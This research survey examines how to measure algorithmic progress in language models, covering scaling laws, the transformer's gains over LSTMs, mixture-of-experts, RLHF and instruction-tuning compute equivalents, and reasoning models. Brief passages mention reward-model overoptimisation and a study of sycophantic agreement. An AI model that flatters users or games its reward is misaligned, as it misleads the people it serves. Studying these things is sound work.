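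Both calculations assume that developers had been following Kaplan's rule, but for many models nobody outside the company knows whether that is true. The assumption also affects the transformer's share, because the 352× gain is for transformers built by Kaplan's rule. A developer who switched from LSTMs to well-proportioned transformers would have gained 352 × 3.7, or about 1,300×.

This correction is an odd sort of breakthrough, because it fixed a mistake in how developers used an existing design. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests that nobody found the mistake sooner because it made little difference until training runs became very large, and because finding it required a series of expensive runs.

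### Why one invention can look like steady progress

A single innovation can produce steady growth in measured efficiency if its curve is steeper than that of the baseline. Suppose that the removable loss is A × C^(−a) for the old method and B × C^(−b) for the new one, with b larger than a. The gain at any level of compute follows in three steps:

1. With compute C, the new method reaches a loss of B × C^(−b).
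2. The old method needs compute C′ to reach the same loss, so A × C′^(−a) = B × C^(−b). Solving for C′ gives (A/B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a).
3. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C, which is (A/B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a − 1).

The first part of the last expression is a constant, and the second grows with C whenever b is larger than a. If b/a is 1.3, the gain is proportional to C^0.3, so ten times the compute roughly doubles the gain, since 10^0.3 is about 2. If the exponents are equal, the gain doesn't depend on compute.

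This expression doesn't include the date, but the training compute of notable models has grown by about 4.1× a year, according to the estimate that Gundlach and colleagues use. With b/a at 1.3, the gain therefore rises by a factor of 4.1^0.3, or about 1.53, each year. Efficiency measured against the old method would improve by 53% a year, even if nobody had found a new idea since the first one.

The fitted exponents for the LSTM and the modern transformer give a b/a of about 1.39, which would mean a rise of about 73% a year, but Gundlach and colleagues report about 63%.

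The measured gain grew smoothly because spending on compute grew smoothly. The eight-month halving time could therefore partly reflect the regular growth of training runs, and not just a regular arrival of new ideas. Studies that rely on published models would have trouble separating the two, because newer models also tend to be larger.

Other estimates assume, like Ho and colleagues, that better methods give the same gain at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines results from many tests into one measure of capability, makes this assumption in its main estimate. An appendix considers gains that vary with scale, but measuring them would take direct comparisons at very different scales, which the paper leaves for future work.

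### The rate depends on the baseline

If the gain grows with compute, the yearly rate depends on which older method is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at 2× relative to dense transformers (the ordinary kind, without experts), a growth rate of zero.

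Both rates describe the same models. The 63% rate measures how quickly the extra compute needed to stay with LSTMs would have grown, but no leading developer has used LSTMs for years. A developer who already trains transformers gains nothing more from having given up LSTMs than the transformer's own scaling curve already predicts. Even if efficiency relative to LSTMs were certain to keep growing exponentially, that would be no reason to expect any improvement on current methods. A forecast that multiplies compute by an efficiency rate has to use a rate and a scaling law with the same baseline.

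Small developers also gained less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, better algorithms may have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only about 20 over the whole period. They estimate that hardware improved 32× over ten years.

Slow progress at small scale may partly reflect researchers' goals. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises the possibility that they developed methods suited to large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If their compute had been fixed, they might have found methods that make better use of small runs.

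### How reliable is the extrapolation?

The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and GPT-3 has about 6,000 times as many. In a survey for Epoch AI, Anson Ho objected that Gundlach and colleagues were extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude, and that the dependence on scale might itself change with scale. Ho still thinks the results considerably support the idea.

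The extrapolation is even longer for the LSTM. A gain of about 1,300× at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP means that an LSTM would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the transformer. The largest LSTM runs used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the LSTM figure lies about eight orders of magnitude beyond the data.

Small errors in the exponents matter a lot over such distances. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by 25% in each direction. When they kept the curves fixed at the loss they had measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×, or about 1.8× to 2.6× a year over eleven years. When they let the whole curve move, the total ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×, but this also changed the losses at the scales they had tested, so the narrower range is more informative. In both cases, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction still supplied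 most of the gain.

The curves fit the measured losses closely, with a margin of at most 0.001 on each exponent. The greater risk is that the LSTMs weren't tuned as well as they could have been. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. When they turned off dropout, a technique that earlier LSTM developers had recommended, the loss of one LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9. The optimiser SGD also seemed much worse for transformers until researchers found the right settings, which greatly narrowed the gap. If better tuning helped large LSTMs more than small ones, the LSTM's exponent would rise and the transformer's share of the gain would fall.

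The models also trained on passages of only 128 tokens, which may have hidden part of the transformer's advantage. Ho and colleagues expect transformers to do relatively better on passages of more than 1,000 tokens. But the LSTMs learned from just 32 tokens at a time, which could have made it harder for them to pick up longer connections. The net effect of these choices is unclear.

Evidence from other experiments is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of speech recognition in which transformers also had a steeper curve than LSTMs, and others that found little change in the exponent across designs. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that the xLSTM, a modernised relative of the LSTM, reaches lower loss than transformers for the same training compute. The xLSTM is a much later design that Gundlach and colleagues deliberately left out, so this result doesn't change the findings about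 the older LSTM. But it suggests that recurrent networks don't have to scale badly, and that some of the transformer's measured advantage reflects how little anyone had improved the LSTM by 2017.

The gap widened from 7.9× to 29× within the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested, so the evidence that it grows with scale doesn't depend on extrapolation. It seems much less certain whether the gain at 2023 scale was 352×, 50× or several thousand.

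They also did no experiments on training data. Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data*, a September 2026 study by Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han, fills part of this gap. Patel and Han took a publicly known method and a public collection of text from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on the different combinations. They compared models trained on different text by their average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a 12× gain over the whole period, and better methods gave a 3.7× gain.

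Patel and Han started from GPT-2, which is already a transformer, so their study can't measure what the transformer contributed. Like Gundlach and colleagues, they found that later design changes brought fairly modest efficiency gains. If data improved efficiency by as much as 12×, the estimate of at most 3× that Gundlach and colleagues took from the literature is too low. However, gains measured in benchmark scores aren't directly comparable with gains measured in loss, and Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models. They also think many design changes were valuable mainly because they made large training runs possible by preventing failures and saving memory, a benefit that counting FLOP largely misses.

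### Do mixture-of-experts gains also grow?

Mixture-of-experts models account for the largest gain among the innovations that Gundlach and colleagues assumed to help equally at every scale. A dense transformer uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits some of its layers into many smaller networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The model can then have far more parameters without using more computation per token.

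Gundlach and colleagues couldn't easily test this in tiny models, so they assumed a gain of 2× based on earlier comparisons. Forethought argues that 2× is too low and that the gain depends strongly on scale, citing two studies of how it changes with compute.

The better-tested of the two is by Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*. They trained more than 300 models and found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense ones grew with compute along a power law. From this they predicted a gain of more than 7× at 10²² FLOP for a model that uses about 3% of its experts at a time. They then trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. After training on the same trillion tokens, the mixture-of-experts model had slightly lower loss and had used about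 a seventh of the compute. The comparison is direct and near the scale of interest, so it doesn't need the long extrapolation in the LSTM result. But both models trained on far more text than is optimal under the Chinchilla rule, and the gain may differ at the optimal ratio of text to parameters.

*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski et al., 2024), the second study that Forethought cites, estimated a gain of 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP, rising above 40× beyond 10²⁵. Its models had at most 3.7 billion parameters, so the higher figure relies on extrapolation. The two studies agree that the gain grows with compute but disagree widely about its size. The 20× estimate is nearly three times what Tian and colleagues predicted for a hundred times more compute.

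Earlier researchers had instead found that the advantage shrinks as models grow. Krajewski and colleagues attributed this to the design of those experiments, which gave every model the same amount of training text, too little for the larger ones, and never varied the size of the experts. In *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) adjusted the amount of text to the budget in more than 280 experiments and also found that savings increased with scale. However, a theoretical analysis, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), identifies conditions in which adding experts mainly shifts the curve and leaves its slope unchanged.

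If mixture-of-experts gave a 7× gain at 2023 scale instead of 2×, the total in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction would rise from 3,360× to about 11,800×, and the transformer's share would fall from 72% to about 63%. That probably overstates the effect up to 2023, because the 7× comes from a carefully optimised design published in 2025. The effect on later years would be larger. As developers trained bigger mixture-of-experts models, efficiency measured against dense transformers would rise each year instead of staying flat, again without a new idea.

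## Can instruction tuning and human feedback be counted as saved compute?

Researchers can express the gains from instruction tuning and human feedback as saved compute, but the amount depends on the test. Davidson and colleagues estimated the compute-equivalent gain for InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI tuned to follow instructions in 2022. They put it at more than 3,900× for following instructions and more than 130× on a few language benchmarks, and found no gain on many others. The 3,900× figure is less reliable than it looks because it is the product of two smaller estimates.

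### How the training works

To get language models to do what users ask, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters in three steps:

1. **Demonstrations.** Contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some of their own. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to predict these responses. This step is instruction tuning.
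2. **Comparisons.** For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to give each response a score.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The tuned model wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scored them. A training procedure called PPO then made high-scoring responses more likely.

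Steps 2 and 3 together are RLHF. The reward model turns two scores into a probability that a person would prefer response A to response B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to raise the probability of the choices contractors made. A ranking of nine responses supplies 36 pairs of responses.

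The reward model is only an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, so a language model could learn to write responses that score well but that people dislike. To limit this, the researchers subtracted a penalty from the score:

r − β × log(p_new / p_old)

The penalty grows as the probability the model gives a response (p_new) rises above the probability it gave that response after step 1 (p_old), and β sets the penalty's strength. The researchers also mixed some pretraining text into step 3, because scores on several standard tests had fallen without it.

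Instruction tuning the largest model took about 0.13% as much compute as pretraining GPT-3, and the reinforcement learning took about 1.6%. Those figures are for final runs, though, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, puts the compute for developing a post-training recipe at 10 to 100 times that of the last few runs. Ouyang and colleagues report that their total, including experiments, was still a fraction of what GPT-3 had cost.

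### What users gained

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's responses over GPT-3's 85% of the time. In one example, the prompt was a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT began a story. InstructGPT also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) on tasks such as summarising, where a response should use only information from the prompt.

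The result that matters most for measuring compute is that contractors preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

These results measure preference, which isn't quite the same as ability. According to the textbook, RLHF tends to make responses longer because it trains models towards the average preferences of many raters, so some of the 85% may reflect style. The 85% probably doesn't reflect the tastes of a few individuals, since contractors who had produced none of the training data ranked the models similarly.

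The choice of data also mattered a lot. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two collections of standard language tasks written as instructions. Both models did slightly worse than the one trained on only the 13,000 demonstrations. Customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and brainstorming, while the collections are weighted towards tasks that a computer can mark easily. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that "algorithmic progress" may be a misnomer because most of it might come from better data. Instruction tuning is a plausible example of progress that came from better data.

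### Where the 3,900 comes from

Davidson and colleagues used a graph from the InstructGPT paper that shows how often contractors preferred each model's responses to those of a fixed reference model. All the GPT-3 models trained on 300 billion tokens, so their training compute is proportional to their size. The largest took about 130 times as much compute as the smallest and about 30 times as much as the middle one.

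Their appendix sets out the rule they also used for Toolformer: when a smaller model with an enhancement beats a larger one without it, the ratio of their training compute is a lower bound on the gain. For InstructGPT, the entry lists three improvements:

| Change | Compared with | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| A well-written prompt | Plain GPT-3 | More than 130× |
| Instruction tuning | GPT-3 with that prompt | More than 30× |
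| RLHF | Instruction tuning alone | More than 130× |

They left out prompting because it is a separate enhancement, and multiplied the other two to get 30 × 130 = 3,900. A footnote to the same passage has 4 × 130 = 520, apparently left over from an earlier draft.

Multiplying the gains assumes that each holds at model sizes where nobody measured it. On the 130× estimate, the 1.3-billion-parameter model with RLHF is at least as good as an instruction-tuned model with about 175 billion parameters. On the 30× estimate, that instruction-tuned model is at least as good as a prompted GPT-3 with about 5 trillion parameters. But the largest untuned model in the study had 175 billion parameters, so the experiments directly support a gain of about 130× over plain GPT-3, and anything beyond that is extrapolation.

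Davidson and colleagues themselves suspect that combining enhancements yields much less than the product of their separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues later found this kind of overlap among the transformer's components. Including the prompt as well would bring the product to more than 500,000×, which is hard to believe.

Two other features of the comparison probably push the number up. RLHF trains a model to produce what raters prefer, which is also what the test measures, so Davidson and colleagues call the metric "overly optimistic". Under the Chinchilla rule, 300 billion tokens was also far too little text for a model of 175 billion parameters, and a better-trained model with the same compute would have been harder to beat.

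### The same invention on other tests

Ouyang and colleagues also ran the models on standard benchmarks. Higher scores are better in every row:

| Test | GPT-3, 1.3B | GPT-3, 175B | InstructGPT, 1.3B | InstructGPT, 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, true answers | 31.2% | 28.4% | 29.7% | 71.2% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 19.3% | 25.1% | 28.5% | 68.9% |
| News summaries (ROUGE-L) | 0.182 | 0.196 | 0.214 | 0.220 |
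| HellaSwag, choosing an ending | 54.9% | 78.1% | 55.2% | 80.7% |
| French to English (BLEU) | 30.7 | 38.9 | 25.8 | 34.3 |
| DROP, reading with arithmetic (F1) | 17.7 | 27.5 | 14.7 | 15.2 |

The "more than 130×" comes from TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and from two summarisation benchmarks. In the first row, the small InstructGPT narrowly beats the large GPT-3, so the appendix's rule gives a gain of more than 130×. But the small GPT-3 beats them both with no tuning, so the same rule would give it a gain of more than 130× too.

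The gain looks more genuine for answers that are both true and informative, since the small InstructGPT gives more of them than either untuned model. The summarisation evidence is more limited than it appears. The paper lists identical scores for the two summarisation benchmarks, probably by mistake, so the real scores for one of them may be missing.

Tuning causes a large loss on the DROP benchmark. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT scores lower than the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3, so tuning hurt the score more than cutting training compute by over 99% would have. Most of the loss disappears when the prompt includes worked examples (the tuned model scores 33.3 and the untuned model 35.3), so the tuned model may have kept the ability but stopped using it in the way the test requires. Davidson and colleagues' summary lists only "no gain" for many benchmarks.

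The measured multiplier for this one invention therefore ranges from below 1/130 to above 130, before anyone multiplies separate gains together. An average over the tests would depend mostly on which tests the forecaster included. This supports the critics' claim about measurement fairly strongly.

### Chain of thought and cleaner data

The gains from other enhancements in the same survey also vary by task. Chain-of-thought prompting gives a model a few examples of step-by-step reasoning, so that it writes out its own reasoning before answering. It needs no extra training, but each answer can take about ten times as much compute. On some mathematics tests, chain of thought improved a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM more than scaling it up to 540 billion parameters would have, a gain of about 9×. On a task that involves joining letters from different words, the gain was more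 than 67×.

The largest PaLM had too little training text for its size, which makes these estimates of the gains too high. Davidson and colleagues therefore made a second estimate with models from Anthropic. On seven of the eight benchmarks, the gain was only 1.2× to 2×. Some of the difference arises because these benchmarks were mostly less mathematical.

Data cleaning is the other contrast. Google researchers made Minerva by further training PaLM on scientific papers, cleaned in a way that kept the mathematical notation intact. This took about 10% as much compute as PaLM's original training. The gain was about 5× on school mathematics problems and a multiple-choice science test, and more than 67× on two harder sets of problems.

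Davidson and colleagues also estimated Minerva's gains by extending a fitted line, which gave 1,700× on one of the harder sets. The figure rose to 1.2 million× when the model also answered many times and submitted its most common answer. They considered some of these estimates implausibly high.

Numbers this unstable are hard to turn into a yearly rate. Eli and Joel, two researchers working on risk assessment with SaferAI, tried to estimate how gains from post-training enhancements had grown over time. They got only very rough figures and concluded that the existing data were not enough without new experiments.

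### When the old method never catches up

The news summary scores in the table suggest that the old method might never match the new one. Untuned GPT-3 scored 0.197 with 6 billion parameters and 0.196 with 175 billion, so it had stopped improving well below the 0.214 of the smallest InstructGPT. If that plateau continues, untuned GPT-3 would not reach 0.214 at any size, and the compute gain is undefined. The evidence supports "more than 130×" as a lower bound, but that is consistent with either a gain of 200× or a gap that no amount of compute can close.

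The results are even stranger when the baseline gets worse with size. On Aqua, a set of algebra problems, the 175-billion-parameter model in the second chain-of-thought estimate had a lower baseline score than the 52-billion-parameter one. The formula gave a gain of 0.05×, which would mean that chain of thought was very harmful, but it actually raised the larger model's score by more than 10 percentage points. Davidson and colleagues call their estimate for Aqua meaningless. They gave no estimates for many AI agents, since a language model alone can't browse the web or run code.

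In other cases, the old method might catch up in principle but run out of text. Davidson and colleagues put GPT-3's training compute at about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Multiplying that by 3,900 gives 1.2 × 10²⁷, about 60 times their estimate for GPT-4. They also use a version of the Chinchilla rule in which the number of training tokens is about twice the square root of the compute, which gives:

2 × √(1.2 × 10²⁷) ≈ 70 trillion tokens

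That is more than 200 times as much text as GPT-3 trained on. A developer might be able to find it, but the 500,000× gain that includes prompting would require roughly 800 trillion tokens. For a large enough gain, the calculation would still produce a value for C′, but there would not be enough text to train the model it describes.

### Is this efficiency at all?

Steven Byrnes would leave RLHF out of the efficiency rate altogether. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* divides progress into five categories:

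- **Better core learning methods.** Byrnes credits these with the transformer and perhaps another 10× since 2018.
- **Longer inputs.** Some innovations let models handle much longer texts. Byrnes considers them very important but doesn't know how to quantify them.
- **Optimisation for particular hardware.** These improvements have a ceiling, since a chip can't run at more than 100% of its capacity.
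- **Better data.** This includes text written by paid experts and text generated by other models.
- **Changes that efficiency doesn't describe.** Byrnes puts RLHF here, along with reasoning training, tools, and the ability to handle images and other media.

Byrnes argues that the changes in the last category, though not unimportant, have little to do with claims that training efficiency improves exponentially. Byrnes wrote the post quickly and disclaims any expertise in training language models.

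A commenter replied that instruction tuning and RLHF are efficiency improvements in the ordinary sense, because a much smaller model with them can match a larger one without them. The InstructGPT result is an example. Byrnes answered that Ho and colleagues had measured perplexity, and that the post was asking whether RLHF could help explain the rate they found. The commenter then argued that perplexity is no longer a suitable measure of progress, since only pretraining reduces it.

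They disagree less than it first appears. RLHF isn't an efficiency gain when measured by loss on ordinary text, but it can be an enormous one when measured by what users prefer. The commenter's definition works wherever a larger untuned model reaches the same result. It works less well for reasoning training, which the commenter also cites in the same comment as making possible things that were "far out of reach" for older models. If those things were out of reach for older models of any size, there is no larger model to compare against.

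The categories of data and algorithms also overlap. Human comparisons and the method for learning from them are each useless without the other, so there may be no good way to divide InstructGPT's gain between data and algorithms.

### Does tuning add abilities or draw them out?

A third possibility, called the superficial alignment hypothesis, is that the untuned model already has most of the abilities and tuning makes them easier to use. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) traces the hypothesis to an experiment in which 1,000 carefully chosen examples were enough to turn a pretrained model into a good assistant. It also cites evidence of steady improvement as post-training data grew, which suggests that tuning changes more than style.

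Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) made the idea measurable in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They ask how short a program can be and still reach a given score on a task, given access to a model. The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a few extra parameters. A short program means the model already held most of what the task requires.

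One experiment tested how well Olmo3-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, followed instructions when a computer could check the results. The best score was 26.6% with random parameters and 68.5% with the pretrained model, but reaching 68.5% took a program of about 25 million bits (3 megabytes). After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits (roughly a kilobyte) hardly improved the score. So post-training made it far easier to reach the good performance that pretraining had made possible.

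However, post-training did more than improve access, because it also raised the best score of SmolLM3, a smaller model, from 49.6% to 70.5%. Some of that gain may come from training examples for this test, which were in both models' post-training data. The program lengths are also only upper bounds, because there might be shorter programs that nobody has found.

Studies of what changes inside models mostly support this view. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that the components that make a model repeat a user's stated opinion already existed before instruction tuning. Tuning more than doubled the average effect of the ten strongest of these components and left the ones that retrieve answers almost unchanged. Research summarised in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests that forcing new knowledge into a model during tuning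 makes it invent facts more often.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), models had to choose between "is" and "are" before stating the answer to an arithmetic problem. Only tuned models learned to choose "is" reliably. Untuned models still gave the correct number after the wrong verb, so they could do the arithmetic but failed to use it in time to choose the verb.

If the old model already has the abilities, the size of the gain depends on how hard researchers try to bring them out. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for prompts that would make GPT-3 follow instructions. When GPT-3 was given the best one, contractors preferred InstructGPT's output 71% of the time, down from 85%.

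Giving untuned models more attempts can remove the gap. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) allowed 20 attempts at each mathematics problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. On school problems, the untuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 solved 95.4% and the tuned version 91.5%. On a harder set, though, tuning raised a 3-billion-parameter version's score from 29.0% to 67.2%. The compute-equivalent gain on such a test could therefore shrink as models grow, whereas the transformer's gain over the LSTM increased. But most users want the first answer to be right, so this kind of test understates what tuning is worth to them.

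*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) found little sign that tuning raises a real performance ceiling. It compared seven pairs of tuned and untuned models on how well they could apply a criterion from its written definition. Tuning raised agreement with a panel of other models by about 0.035 where performance was already improving, but by only 0.008 where it had reached a plateau, which was not distinguishable from zero. The panel models were also tuned, which if anything should have favoured the tuned models.

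The evidence suggests that instruction tuning and RLHF mostly made existing abilities usable, though they also added some new ones. A figure such as 3,900× is therefore a poor guide to future progress, since it partly measures how badly plain GPT-3 used what it had learned. A developer whose models already follow instructions can't get most of that gain again.

Reasoning training may be different. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* argues that reasoning abilities are less superficial than earlier findings implied. In experiments with very small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share of compute to spend on reinforcement learning grew with the budget, rising from 5% to 32% for the smallest model.

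## Did reinforcement learning for reasoning break the trend?

Reinforcement learning for reasoning probably broke the trend on tests of mathematics and programming. The first reasoning models, released in late 2024, scored well above the trend of earlier models, and the best scores have since risen about twice as fast as before. It is much less clear how much of this reflects better efficiency, because developers also began to use far more compute for reinforcement learning and for each answer.

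### How reasoning training works

Chain-of-thought prompting mostly gets a model to imitate the reasoning in its training text, while reasoning training rewards it for steps that lead to a correct answer. OpenAI released the first prominent model trained this way, o1-preview, in September 2024 and the full o1 that December. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, while its ordinary model, GPT-4o, solved 12%.

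OpenAI kept the details of its method private. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own in January 2025, along with a model called R1. The simplest version, R1-Zero, started from a pretrained model and repeated four steps:

1. Give the model a problem whose answer a computer can check.
2. Have the model write several solutions, each with its reasoning and a final answer.
3. Reward each solution according to whether the final answer is correct.
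4. Adjust the parameters so that solutions with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

The size of the adjustment depends on how a solution compares with the others for the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of 16 solutions are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct solution gets a normalized reward of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If the model solves a problem every time or never, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from it, so the problems have to be neither too easy nor too hard.

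DeepSeek trained R1-Zero to reason through reinforcement learning, without giving it written examples of reasoning. During training, its solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and its AIME score rose from about 16% to more than 70%. For the final R1, DeepSeek added written examples, partly to make the reasoning easier to read.

Reasoning training changes the model's parameters and also makes the model write much more before it answers. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more computation for each answer.

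### What a break in the trend would look like

A new method could cause a one-time jump in efficiency, after which progress continues at its old pace, or it could permanently speed up progress. It could also cause no visible change in the trend, if the trend already depended on inventions of about this size.

These possibilities lead to very different forecasts. With a halving time of eight months, efficiency grows about 33,000-fold in ten years. A one-time gain of 10× would raise that to about 330,000-fold. If the halving time fell permanently to four months, the ten-year gain would be about a billion-fold.

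### How much training compute was o1 worth?

Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the size of the jump for Epoch AI in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). For each benchmark, they used OpenAI's GPT models to fit an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its pretraining compute. They then divided the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score by GPT-4o's compute. The gain was about 9× on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions.

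Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so on this curve an ordinary GPT model would need about 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to match o1. Ho and Berg think o1 probably took less than 20% more training compute than GPT-4o.

They repeated the calculation for two sets of mathematics problems, and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can reason at length. The estimates for the Claude models ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central value of about 10×, and the estimates for the GPT models were broadly similar. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a 10× gain would normally take a little over two years.

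Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so Ho and Berg could estimate how much of the gain came from the training and how much from the longer thinking. Each contributed about half on a logarithmic scale, so a total gain of 10× would mean roughly 3× from each.

Ho and Berg suggest that reasoning may have brought a larger gain than the transformer, at least on these benchmarks. That is consistent with Ho and colleagues' estimate, from published models, of a 7.2× gain from the transformer, but Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation to 2023 puts the transformer's gain at 352×.

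The gain also varied between tests. With the largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times as large on a mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Ho and Berg then compared reasoning and ordinary models on all the benchmarks with suitable pairs. The reasoning models scored essentially no better on about 10% of these benchmarks, and more than 5 percentage points better on most of the others. Scores barely improved on GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken, and on a test of creative writing.

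One explanation is that reasoning training works best when a computer can check the answer. This doesn't explain every case, since reasoning models also did better on a test with open-ended answers. But most benchmarks have checkable answers, so the finding that scores improved on 90% of them probably overstates how widely reasoning helps in ordinary work.

Ho and Berg call their estimates highly uncertain. They fitted their curves to only a few models, some models may have seen the test questions in training, and nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet is just Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. They also attributed all of the GPT models' improvement to compute, although OpenAI's methods improved too. This overstates the effect of compute, so the true gain from reasoning could be larger than they estimated.

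### Paying more for each answer

The compute-equivalent gain measures only training compute, but a reasoning model takes more compute to run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generates two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even without extended thinking, and extended thinking multiplies its output by another 10 to 20.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that most of the benefit comes from this extra writing. In October 2025 he plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the number of tokens it wrote at different thinking budgets. The scores rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of tokens. He then measured how far Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell below that line, which shows how much better the new model is when both write the same amount. The rest of the improvement comes from writing more.

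| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Ho and Berg found an even split, but they counted the gain from the version without extended thinking as the effect of training alone, although that version already wrote longer answers. Ord's method corrects for this. A straight line can't continue past 100%, but Ord also tried S-shaped curves and still found that longer answers contributed much more than training.

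The two contributions behind these shares depend on each other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet might not have gained 28 points by writing 30 times as much, because reasoning training taught the newer model to use the extra tokens well. Ord accepts this. The table is therefore better evidence about who pays for the improvement than about what caused it. A developer pays for training once, but someone has to pay for the longer answers every time the model is used.

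Whether reasoning saves money overall depends on how long the model thinks. Suppose a developer spends 1 unit on training a model and 1 unit on running it. Reasoning that makes answers ten times as long would raise the total from 2 units to about 11. If the developer instead trained an ordinary model with ten times the compute, the Chinchilla rule implies that it would have about 3.2 times as many parameters and cost proportionally more to run, for a total of about 13.2. If the two models perform equally well, neither option is much cheaper than the other. But if reasoning makes answers 30 times as long, it brings the total to about 31 units, and the larger model is much cheaper.

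### Could a larger model do without the written steps?

Some problems may require written reasoning no matter how much compute is used in training. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. If it has to answer immediately, the whole calculation must fit into those layers, however long the problem is.

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and the text lists a long series of swaps. A person would follow the swaps one at a time. A transformer can do the same if it writes down the ball's position after each swap, because each new token then requires only one simple step. It can use what it has already written, so the amount of calculation grows with the length of its output.

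William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer that answers without writing intermediate steps can do only calculations that fit into a circuit of fixed depth. Complexity theorists widely believe that a problem like the five cups, with any number of swaps, doesn't fit. Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that a transformer that can write enough intermediate steps can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in reasonable (polynomial) time. Guhao Feng and colleagues obtained a related result for arithmetic and systems of equations. To solve these problems directly, a transformer of fixed depth would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem, but one of constant size can solve them by writing out the steps.

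The results don't imply that every compute-equivalent gain is infinite, because developers can add layers and real tests have problems of limited length. In the cups example, a model could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. That takes about 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million, so a somewhat deeper model could track the cups without writing out steps. Nobody knows a similar shortcut for running an arbitrary computer program, where each step may depend on the one before. A program with 10,000 steps might need on the order of 10,000 layers, and GPT-3 has 96. The compute-equivalent gain from writing out steps could therefore be small for short problems and extremely large for long ones.

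The theory also doesn't directly describe the change from GPT-4o to o1. GPT-4o could already write out its reasoning, so it wasn't bound by the limit on answering at once. Ho and Berg compared two models that both write out steps, though o1 had learned to do so better and at greater length. The theorems don't rule out a finite gain of 9× in that case. The proofs concern what a transformer could do with the best possible parameters, which training may not find.

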